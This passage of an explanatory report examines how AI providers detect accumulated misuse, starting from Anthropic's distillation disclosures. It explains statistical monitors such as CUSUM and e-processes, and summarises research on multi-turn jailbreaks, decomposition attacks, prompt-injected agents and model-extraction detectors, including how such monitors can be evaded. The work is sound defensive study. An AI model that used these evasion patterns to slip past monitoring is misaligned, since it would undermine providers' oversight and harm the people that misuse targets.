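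Anthropic published only one prompt, an approximation of those it had seen, with instructions for the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. Many office workers could have written it. Anthropic became suspicious because variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. It lists three marks of such a campaign: massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training a model.

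The case is evidence about repetition and concentration but not about growth, because Anthropic did not describe the accounts as asking for increasing amounts.

The volume is also less striking per account. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 each. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. If an average account was active for a month, it had about 22 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Some accounts must have been far busier than others, but many probably looked ordinary until Anthropic added them together.

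### What repetition proved, and what needed other data

Anthropic could conclude little from repetition alone, except that somebody wanted many answers of one kind. An analytics company with a product built on Claude might want the same. It would put a fixed instruction, much like the sample prompt, in front of every customer's question, and could send tens of thousands of them on a busy day. A university group comparing models would also send long runs of similar questions.

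Copying is a more likely explanation when the requested answers match valuable training material. But someone has to judge what the answers would be useful for, and the best answers for training a coding model are often the ones programmers want anyway.

Anthropic needed other evidence to show that the accounts were acting together. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Each of these facts alone could have an innocent explanation. An employer may pay for forty staff with one card, and scheduled jobs at unrelated companies often start on the hour. Shared cards and matching schedules are much harder to explain among accounts presented as unrelated. This evidence is also more independent of request volume than a second measure of volume would be, because a busy season can raise both measures of volume but doesn't lead unrelated businesses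 to share a card.

Repetition alone could not reveal which companies were making the requests. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and metadata, the information that accompanies a request besides its text. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

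The purpose was hardest to establish. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. It also observed that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This is weaker evidence than the match with the product plans, because an ordinary customer who wants the best available model might switch just as fast.

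A later case shows that it can be hard to infer a requester's purpose from the volume of requests. Anthropic reports that an app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. A popular, honest companion app could produce just as many requests, and equally repetitive ones, but its users would know they were talking to a machine.

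### Replies, and reports from other companies

The three developers accused in February had not replied to Fox News when it published its story, and TechInformed found no public response from any of them. The closest to a rebuttal is in a Global Times article about Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. He is right that it is common, as Anthropic itself says, but neither point explains the accounts. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper.

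OpenAI made a similar complaint eleven days before Anthropic's, in a letter of 12 February to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The News reports that OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees get around its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. This accusation too depends on knowing who held the accounts. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters. Computer Weekly also notes that American developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

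Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's model Gemini. Google inferred the purpose from the breadth of the questions, which suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages across a wide variety of tasks. Anthropic, by contrast, had treated a narrow focus as the telltale sign. The two findings are compatible if the narrow focus is on a capability rather than a topic, because someone copying the ability to reason needs examples of it on many subjects. A monitor that measured only variety of topic could mistake such a campaign for ordinary use.

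Google Threat Intelligence Group also attributes copying attempts to private companies and researchers worldwide, so the practice is evidently not confined to the Chinese developers that Anthropic and OpenAI name.

Klein called the gains from the copying "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. In *How distillation is used today*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing as natolambert, says that developers use datasets of around a million prompts for one common stage of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would fill only part of such a dataset, while MiniMax's 13 million could fill several.

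### Later campaigns

By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and published counts for five of them. Each daily average below is the total divided by the number of days in the period, with May to July counted as 92 days.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
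| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its total in the February disclosure. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at finding it, and we cannot tell which from the counts alone. The Alibaba figures have also changed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* covers a June letter to US senators in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The periods behind the two Alibaba figures only partly overlap, and Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba since the letter, but its September report does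 not reconcile the two figures.

Alibaba's campaign would have stood out on several of the measures. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, and every request carried the same instruction. Xiaomi's requests came through more than 1,500 accounts, averaging about 13 per account per day.

Network evidence was ambiguous too. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access through the same intermediaries. Anyone who assumed a shared network meant a single requester would have blamed one company for the others' requests.

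The NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies in September, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. Their advisory gives the accusations official support, but it is not a second independent signal if the agencies relied on the AI companies' own records. Its dates also call for some caution, because the agencies list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025.

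In some of the newer cases, the copying involves hardly any repetition. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, and kept at least some of the answers for training. Each account averaged between five and six requests a day, on whatever subjects the customers asked about. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors that had recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. Those people had made the requests for their own purposes, so even a perfect record of size, growth and similarity would not have pointed to SenseTime.

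## Statistical methods for detecting accumulation

When the evidence of misuse is in an account's own requests, the provider has to combine them into one number that it can compare with a threshold. Several standard methods do this, and they differ in how much of the account's history they keep and how quickly they react to a change. The more elaborate methods can raise an alarm earlier.

### Caps, windows and buckets

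The simplest method is a fixed cap on the running total. If the cap is 1,000 messages, the outreach account trips it on day 6. Nothing drops out of the total, so a cap also catches slow accumulation. An account that requests a steady 40 messages a day passes 1,000 on day 26. But every customer who stays long enough will pass the cap too, and the total doesn't show whether the messages came in a burst or over a year.

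The provider can restart the count each month, as with a monthly spending cap. But a customer whose busy period spans the end of a month could then use nearly 2,000 messages in two days.

A sliding window avoids this by always adding up the most recent days, for example the last seven. The provider has to store seven daily amounts instead of one total. With a limit of 1,000, the outreach account still reaches the limit on day 6, because all six days fall inside the window. The account at 40 a day never does, since its seven-day total stays at 280. An account at 140 a day would never reach it either, although it would receive 51,100 messages in a year.

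A token bucket allows short bursts but limits the long-run rate. The tokens here are permits, not the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose each account has a bucket that holds up to 500 permits, starts full and gains 100 every night. Each message uses one permit. The outreach account starts each of the first four days with a full bucket, then has 440 permits on day 5 and 220 on day 6, when its request for 640 messages fails. Over n days, no account can receive more than 500 + 100(n − 1) messages. The provider stores only the number of permits left, so it has no record of earlier bursts once the bucket is full again.

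In a decaying sum, old messages count for less and less. If D is the sum and q is the day's amount, the provider might use

Dₜ = 0.9 × Dₜ₋₁ + qₜ.

A message from a week ago then counts for about half as much as one from today. In the outreach example, D is 20, 58, 132, 279, 571 and 1,154 on successive days, so it passes 1,000 on day 6. For an account with a steady daily amount, D levels off at ten times that amount, so at 40 messages a day it approaches 400. Someone who comes back after a month's break starts with about 4% of their old score.

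### Averaged risk scores

Many monitors give each message a risk score between 0 and 1 instead of counting messages, and then have to combine the scores. An average may seem the natural choice, but it can't register persistence. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive, then replacing every score with the largest one, s_max, can only raise the sum. Therefore

(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ s_max.

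Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, examines the problem of averaging message scores in proxies, the filters between a customer's software and the model. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, a user can keep sending messages that score 0.5 without triggering it, because the average stays at 0.5. Corll wrote nine test attacks, and five averaged between 0.3 and 0.5 even though every user message in them contained a suspicious phrase.

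Corll's alternative starts with the highest score in the conversation and adds bonuses and 0.45 times the share of messages that matched a suspicious pattern. Four messages at 0.5 now score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. In a test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). Nearly all the harmless conversations were real exchanges with ChatGPT, while Corll assembled most of the attacks from a collection of hostile prompts.

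The results depend heavily on how the weights line up with the threshold. When Corll replaced the factor of 0.45 with a lower value and raised it in small steps, the share of attacks caught jumped from 77.4% at 0.375 to 89.8% at 0.400. One class of attacks had a highest score of 0.3, and at that value of the factor, 0.400, the persistent ones all reached 0.7.

The formula's score rises with the share of suspicious messages, not their number. A conversation of four messages that each score 0.5 gets 0.95, and so does a conversation of 400 such messages. The formula corrects the worst fault of the average, but it doesn't accumulate as a running total does.

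One of the bonuses is close to a test of repetition. The formula adds 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages have more than half of their three-word phrases in common. This alone reaches the threshold, even without a suspicious phrase, so the filter would block a charity that asked for 20, 40, 80 and 160 appeals in one conversation, using the same long wording each time. The 90.8% is for the whole formula, so it doesn't measure how well this bonus works alone.

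### CUSUM

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up how far each observation exceeds an expected level. E. S. Page published it in 1954 as a method of continuous inspection. It needs a baseline, an allowance for ordinary variation and an alarm level.

For the outreach account, take 20 messages a day as the baseline and let x be the number of doublings above it. The allowance is one doubling, and the alarm comes when the score G reaches 5:

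xₜ = log₂(qₜ / 20)

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 1)

| Day | Messages | x | G | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 2 | 1 | 140 |
| 4 | 160 | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| 5 | 320 | 4 | 6 | 620 |
| 6 | 640 | 5 | 10 | 1,260 |

CUSUM raises the alarm on day 5, when the total is 620, one day before the 1,000-message cap triggers. If the provider runs the check before answering, it can stop the account at 300 messages with CUSUM and at 620 with the cap.

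A steady 40 messages a day gives x = 1, which the allowance cancels, so G never rises above 0, even though the account would receive 14,600 messages in a year. CUSUM can still raise an alarm when daily use isn't growing. At a steady 80 a day, G rises by 1 each day and the alarm comes on day 5, after 400 messages. At 41 a day, the alarm would take 141 days. A provider concerned about both slow accumulation and sudden increases would need to keep a cap alongside CUSUM.

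A token bucket does nearly the same calculation with raw amounts. The number of missing permits rises with every message, falls by 100 a night and never drops below zero. Taking logarithms gives less weight to one very large day and more to a run of moderately high ones. The provider then also needs a special rule for days without messages, because zero has no logarithm. If it treats an idle day as an ordinary day of 20 messages, G falls by 1.

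George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for a given rate of false alarms, no method has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting a change than CUSUM. The proof assumes that the statistician knows how the data behave before and after the change, which a provider rarely does. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the monitoring of language models as a problem of detecting change, but suggests that the relevant change may be in how each observation depends on earlier ones. That seems right for growing requests, since today's amount is usually related to yesterday's.

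#### The same alarm for a legitimate business

Suppose a bakery starts taking Christmas orders and uses the model to write a personal confirmation to each customer. It needs 20 on the first day, then 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. G is again 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, and the alarm goes off on day 5. The formula uses only the daily amounts, so any setting that flags the fraudster on a given day also flags the bakery that day.

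G can be high for a large business even without growth. The hospital that sends 50,000 appointment reminders a month averages about 1,670 a day, which is more than six doublings above 20, so G would pass 5 on the first day. G would stay near zero if the provider used the hospital's own usual amount as the baseline, but a new account doesn't have one yet.

Automatically updating the baseline creates the opposite problem. In the extreme case, the baseline is always the previous day's amount, so x equals 1 on each day the amount doubles. The allowance cancels this, and the alarm never goes off, even for the fraudster.

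### Likelihood ratios and e-processes

Each additional check of an account gives a provider another chance to flag it wrongly. If the provider tests each day's use separately with a 5% false positive rate, and the days are independent, it will flag about 51% of innocent accounts within two weeks. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) makes the general point that if checks with an ordinary fixed test threshold continue for long enough, chance alone will produce an alarm.

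Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, accumulates evidence by multiplying the result so far by each new observation's likelihood ratio.

Suppose the provider records only whether an account has at least doubled its amount since the day before, and assumes that the daily probability of this is 50% for a misusing account and 10% for a legitimate one. A doubling then multiplies the evidence M by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a day without one multiplies it by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The outreach account starts at M = 1 and reaches 5 on day 2, 25 on day 3, 125 on day 4, 625 on day 5 and 3,125 on day 6.

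Wald's test has two boundaries. If the provider accepts 1% false alarms and 20% missed cases, it declares misuse when M reaches about 80 and declares the account legitimate when M falls to about 0.2. The outreach account crosses the upper boundary on day 4, after 300 messages. An account with three ordinary days in a row crosses the lower one, and the test ends. Ending the test there suits an inspector who has to accept or reject a batch of goods, but an account that is harmless this week may be misused next week.

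#### A guarantee that holds at any time

The provider can drop the lower boundary and keep multiplying. The result is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value for a legitimate account is at most 1, no matter when the provider stops and looks. In the example, the provider multiplies a legitimate account's M by 5 one day in ten and by 5/9 on the other nine, so the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1.

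M therefore behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100, because a higher chance would make the bets favourable. If the provider raises the alarm when M reaches 1/α, a legitimate account has a probability of at most α of ever triggering it, however often the provider checks. This is Ville's inequality. With α at 1%, the alarm level is 100, which the outreach account passes on day 4.

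*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which does this with scores from a program that checks a model's work step by step. Its likelihood ratio compares how common a run of scores is among wrong answers with how common it is among correct ones. When the developers calibrate the system on a limited sample, the guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability.

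The provider also has to guess how often a misuser's requests double, but it can average M over several guesses instead of relying on one. If it gives equal weight to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, M is 41 after two doublings and 306 after three, so the alarm still comes on day 4. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses this kind of mixture to decide when to withdraw a deployed AI system after a series of unsafe events. The proof holds even if the events are dependent, as long as the probability of an event in normal operation never exceeds the reference rate, whatever has happened before.

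Growing businesses break that condition. If a bakery's orders doubled yesterday, they are more likely than usual to double again today, so the probability of doubling may be well above 10% when M is already high. The limit on false alarms then doesn't apply to the bakery.

The data used to set the reference rate must also match the data the provider later monitors. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which uses an e-process to look for theft of a model's parameters, assumes that the prompts, model, hardware and serving software are the same in both periods and that the operator knows the server was clean during calibration. Customer demand changes with the season, and the provider can't be sure that all the accounts it calibrated on were innocent. Even if every assumption holds and the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, false alarms can far outnumber real cases when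 misuse is rare.

#### Changes that come late

M shrinks the longer an account behaves normally. After 30 days without a doubling, M is about 0.00000002, and the account would need 14 doublings in a row for M to reach 100. If the account started at 20 messages a day, the fourteenth doubling would be a request for 327,680 messages a day.

CUSUM avoids this because it works with logarithms and never lets the score fall below zero, so an account's quiet weeks can't offset later suspicious requests. The drawback is that it has no fixed limit on the probability of a false alarm. An innocent account that stays long enough will eventually trigger one, so statisticians describe CUSUM by the average time between false alarms.

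*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) combines the two ideas. It builds e-processes from Wald's likelihood ratio and takes a weighted sum of them to detect a failure that emerges partway through testing. The sum is itself an e-process, so the guarantee still holds. If the provider in the example ran one e-process for each possible starting day in a year, with equal weights, six doublings after the quiet month would be enough instead of 14.

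The table compares the methods at the settings used above. "Steady limit" is the highest constant daily amount that never raises an alarm.

| Method | Stored for each account | Outreach alarm | Steady limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 1,000 | One total | Day 6 | None |
| Seven-day window, 1,000 | Seven daily amounts | Day 6 | 142 |
| Token bucket, 500 plus 100 a night | Permits left | Day 6 | 100 |
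| Decaying sum, 1,000 | One discounted total | Day 6 | 100 |
| CUSUM, alarm at 5 | One score | Day 5 | 40 |
| E-process on doublings, alarm at 100 | Evidence and yesterday's amount | Day 4 | No limit |

The table shows that only the cap limits how much an account can collect in the long run. The e-process reacts first because it tests only for doubling, so it would not flag an account that requested a steady million messages a day. Different settings would change the day on which each method reacts, so the table doesn't show that an e-process is generally faster than a window.

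### Experiments on detecting accumulated risk

Researchers often report a detector's performance as the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two harmful cases score 8 and 5 and two harmless ones score 6 and 2. The harmful case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

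The experiments below test detection of harmful content or decomposition, not of unusual quantity. Three of them give harmful and harmless records similar lengths, so a detector couldn't do well by counting. They can show whether accumulating evidence helps when individual messages contain some sign of harm, but not when only the amount is unusual.

#### CUSUM on conversations

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses CUSUM to detect gradual persuasion, which they call a multi-turn jailbreak. The system computes a risk score r from the internal activations of the model Qwen2.5-7B before each reply. It takes the log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), subtracts the average for harmless conversations and adds the result to G, which again cannot fall below zero. If G is high but below the alarm level, the system runs two sets of simulations of the next three turns, one with hostile messages and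 one with harmless messages. It raises the alarm early if the two sets end very differently.

The researchers tested SafeDream on three collections of jailbreak conversations, the largest of which has 30,695 conversations. For each one, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. SafeDream's AUC was between 0.908 and 0.915, and it flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of the harmless conversations. On average, its alarm came slightly more than one turn before the model complied. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82, and their first alarms came on average after the model had complied.

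Yan and colleagues also tested the system on the largest collection with only CUSUM removed. Without CUSUM, the system detected more jailbreaks (93.8% instead of 88.7%) and detected them earlier (1.49 turns before compliance instead of 1.11), but it also flagged more harmless conversations (13.8% instead of 7.9%). In this system, waiting for evidence to build up slowed detection and reduced false alarms. CUSUM's reputation for speed is based on comparing methods at the same rate of false alarms, which this test didn't do.

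When the researchers shuffled the turns, the AUC of the component that tracks the conversation fell from 0.908 to 0.633. Shuffling would not change a plain total. All the experiments used one fairly small model, and the method requires access to its internal activations.

#### Combining several signals

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik use the term "conversational risk accumulation" for conversations that become unsafe even though each turn looks acceptable. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), they measure how far a conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether the model is refusing less often.

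The third measure uses a six-turn window. The researchers point out that it needs a full window of observations after the change before it can raise an alarm. That is a long delay in their test conversations of eight user turns each.

The new benchmark uses conversations of a fixed length to avoid a flaw in an existing dataset, CoSafe. Every risky conversation in CoSafe had three user turns and every harmless one had a single turn, so a program that only counted turns had a perfect AUC of 1. The new benchmark has 1,200 conversations, half of them risky. The risky half covers prohibited instructions split into fragments, gradual wearing down of refusals, and personal details that become sensitive in combination. The harmless half covers matching topics.

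A simple weighted sum of the three measures had an AUC of only 0.598. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of risky conversations, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones. A small neural network that processed the measures turn by turn had an AUC of 0.993 and a false positive rate of 0.8%. But when the researchers had a language model reword the conversations, the network's AUC fell to 0.829 and its false positive rate rose to 42.5%. It had apparently learned the wording of the benchmark as well as the pattern of risk. Another version, trained so that its internal summary would not reveal the type of threat, had an AUC of 0.919 both before and after the rewording.

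The original network also did poorly on some types of threat it hadn't seen in training. Mishra and colleagues left out one type at a time and tested the network on the missing type. The AUC was 1.000 for worn-down refusals, 0.447 for fragmented instructions and 0.000 for personal details. An AUC of zero means that the network rated every harmless conversation as riskier than every risky one. The harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the risky ones used invented people. The software that looks for personal names found more of them in the harmless conversations, so the tally of sensitive information was higher for that group.

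A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either. The researchers tested the network, still trained only on artificial conversations, on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. The AUC was 0.919, but at the threshold they had chosen on the artificial data, the network caught only 20.7% of the attacks. It usually scored attacks higher than ordinary chats, but most attacks still scored below the threshold.

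In the main benchmark, a general-purpose language model given the whole conversation had a perfect AUC. Mishra and colleagues regard this method as too slow and expensive for routine use, and it classifies the conversation once at the end instead of scoring each turn. It might not help much with the outreach messages, since the text alone may not show whether the charity exists.

#### Keeping the most suspicious requests

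Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested memory that lasts across sessions. They took biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse and split them into harmless-looking parts. For comparison, they also split similar questions that the models answer. They then simulated users with 10 to 400 past queries each. A classifier scored every query for harm, and the system kept up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring queries in a buffer. A language model used this buffer to classify the user as harmful or not.

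The gain depended on which model read the buffer. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, trained on examples of the same attacks, improved from an AUC of 0.76 on single queries to 0.79 on users. Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, was better at finding connections between queries and improved from 0.71 to 0.86.

The researchers also tried a sliding window of each user's latest queries, fewer than 100 because of the classifier's input limit. This worked well when about half of a user's queries were harmful, but when harmful queries were rare, newer harmless ones pushed them out of the window. The buffer performed better because it keeps an old query as long as it remains among the most suspicious. Even so, its precision, the share of flagged users who are harmful, fell as harmful queries became rarer.

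One likely reason is that a busy innocent user gives the classifier more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly gives a high score to 5% of harmless queries, someone with 20 queries would have about one mistake in the buffer, while someone with 400 would have about 20. The language model would then be reading a record made up mostly of false warnings.

A buffer of this kind can also represent only a limited quantity. If all 1,260 outreach messages were separate requests with similar scores, the buffer would hold 30 of them and would look the same after 30 messages as after 1,260.

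#### Crediting only timely alarms

To decide whether a flag is timely, Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when an agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, decides to send it at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless, and one at message 71 would come after the passwords had been sent.

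Their benchmark contains about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work, and they tested 17 monitor configurations on it. Some transcripts involve decomposition by the user. In others, the agent reads a web page or email that contains hidden malicious instructions. The results below are for decomposition, with the language model Gemma 4 as the monitor. All three monitors flagged fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts.

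| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current agent message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |

Giving the monitor the whole conversation raised the AUC but halved the share of timely flags, almost entirely because flags came too early. Many were on preparatory steps, and the monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to anything. Prompting it to assess what the agent was doing recovered much of the loss in timely flags.

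The best configuration, a monitor that first extracted relevant passages and then scored them, reached 49.5%. These shares are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used to measure the results. When they chose thresholds on separate data, the figures for Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

The harm window is harder to apply to growing quantities, because a fraudster's 20th email may already have cheated someone and no single later email completes the harm. The share of the total that an alarm prevents might be a better measure. In the outreach example, a CUSUM check that runs before the provider answers stops the last two requests, which make up 960 of the 1,260 messages, or 76%. The cap stops only the final 640, or 51%. If the sender were the charity, the provider would be withholding the same shares of its legitimate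 appeals.

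## Detection that does not name the sensitive target

A running total or a CUSUM score works without any description of fraud. A provider could apply the same formula to fundraising emails, concert tickets or chemistry questions, and in that sense the monitor does not name its target. But "does not name its target" can mean three things, and a system that fits one meaning may not fit the others.

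Detection that does not name the sensitive target may mean that the provider has no list of dangerous subjects. This approach is attractive because a list can't include harms that nobody has thought of. Someone who drew up a list with malware and weapons in mind would probably leave out fake dating profiles, yet an app studio used Claude to run thousands of them.

Not naming the target may also mean that a list exists but users cannot see it. Publishing some lists would give people dangerous information. If biologists discovered that a little-known virus could start a pandemic, a public list of forbidden viruses that included it would reveal the discovery. People could also use a published list to stay just outside it. A provider might keep a threshold secret for that reason too, although nobody could learn how to do harm from the number itself.

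It may also mean that the people who review alerts do not see what users wrote. This protects privacy, because prompts can contain medical letters, contracts and unpublished research. It is separate from hiding the list of sensitive targets, since staff could read every prompt while the list stays secret, or see only totals while enforcing a list that anyone can download.

### Volume, timing and near-duplicates

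The least intrusive monitoring uses records that a provider needs for billing anyway: which account sent a request, when it arrived, and how many tokens the prompt and the answer contained. A program can use these to calculate daily totals, the gaps between requests and how much their lengths vary. Suppose the account holder in the outreach example sends a separate request for each of the sixth day's 640 messages. The log might show 640 prompts of almost the same length, two seconds apart. A reader could conclude that software sent the prompts and that they probably use a template, but couldn't tell that the messages ask for donations.

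Near-duplicate detection also compares requests with one another. A program processes the text or image, but it only measures how alike two requests are and does not sort them by subject. Researchers developed the method to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Someone can trick a classifier into mislabelling a photograph of a dog by altering it very slightly, but finding the right alteration may take thousands of attempts, each of which looks like a normal photograph of a dog.

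Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for the series of attempts instead of the altered photograph:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give similar numbers to different versions of the same picture.
2. The service stores these numbers for each account for a limited time.
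3. When a new image arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar earlier images from that account and calculates their average distance from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the service flags the account. It can then clear the stored numbers and ban the user.

The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it, and tested the system on a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. One known attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. Another needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both rates are about one detection for every 51 queries. The system needs 50 earlier images before it can flag anything, so if it starts over after each detection, it caught these attacks as quickly as its design allowed.

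The 0.1% figure applies to a user who sends unrelated photographs. But a birdwatcher whose camera photographs the same feeder every minute might trigger the alarm constantly.

*PRADA* (2018) detects attempts to copy an image classifier by testing whether the distances between an account's queries follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Distances between ordinary queries tend to follow one, but some copying attacks mix real images with artificial ones, which distorts the distribution. *PRADA* acknowledges that the method depends on knowing what ordinary queries look like on a particular service. *D-ADD* (2025) found the method insensitive to several more general kinds of copying attack.

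Later systems compare short fingerprints of the images, called hashes, which takes less computation than measuring distances. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a test for patterns in how the classifier's answers change over time, because when an attacker adjusts an image step by step, the answers also change step by step.

These methods need changes before they work on text. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), PRADA and a similar system assume that an account is either entirely legitimate or contains a complete copying attempt. The paper's detector instead compares a window of recent traffic, which may mix several customers' requests, with earlier windows that the operator believes were harmless.

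Repetition is also weaker evidence in text than in images. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to submit 14,000 versions of one dog picture, but businesses that use templates send thousands of nearly identical prompts. If the account holder in the outreach example requested each message separately, a detector that needed 50 similar requests could raise an alarm at the 51st message, on day 2. That is sooner than any of the statistical methods in the previous section, but the charity would set off the alarm at the same message. If the account holder made only one request a day, as in the original example, the detector would have six requests to compare, too few to raise an alarm.

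### Grouping anonymous requests by purpose

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats near-duplicates in the opposite way, giving a request that closely resembles an earlier one the same decision. The system looks for decomposition on a service that cannot tell its users apart, where one person's requests arrive mixed with everyone else's. It uses no account names or network addresses, but it processes the text of every request.

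Two neural networks turn each request into numbers, one to represent its literal meaning and the other to represent its purpose. The researchers trained the second network on harmful tasks and the separate pieces of each task, adjusting it until the pieces of one task ended up close together. A question about old wiring and another about circuit breakers have little in common on the surface, but the network may place them together if both are useful for the same insurance fraud. The researchers used harmless requests only as points to push the harmful groups away from. They did not pull the harmless requests together, because that would have squeezed all ordinary use into one small region and blurred its boundary with misuse.

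When a request arrives, TwinGate first compares its literal meaning with that of every stored request. If it finds a close match, it repeats the earlier decision. Otherwise, it compares purposes and blocks the request if any stored request has a similar enough purpose. The first piece of a harmful task therefore usually gets through, because it has nothing to match.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, including the pieces of 8,681 harmful tasks and about 250,000 harmless ones. They reserved a tenth of the tasks for testing. TwinGate caught over 76% of harmful cases and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that reviewed a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%.

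A harmful task counts as caught if TwinGate blocks any of its pieces, while the false positive rate applies to individual requests. At a rate of 0.2%, someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day has a nearly 10% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once each day, assuming the errors are independent.

TwinGate also acts on very little evidence. In one test, it first intervened at request 2.65 on average, after the user had received one or two answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

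TwinGate does not need an expert to write a list of subjects, but its harmful training tasks came from four published collections of dangerous requests. It was tested on new tasks from the same collections, so the results show that it can recognise new examples of familiar harms. They do not show whether it would recognise a harm outside those collections.

TwinGate would not detect growing quantities in any case. If it allows the first fundraising email, it also allows the other 1,259 because they are close matches. Sun and colleagues designed this rule to protect people who repeat innocent requests, and removing it made the system markedly worse even on test data without duplicates.

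### The pattern of an agent's actions

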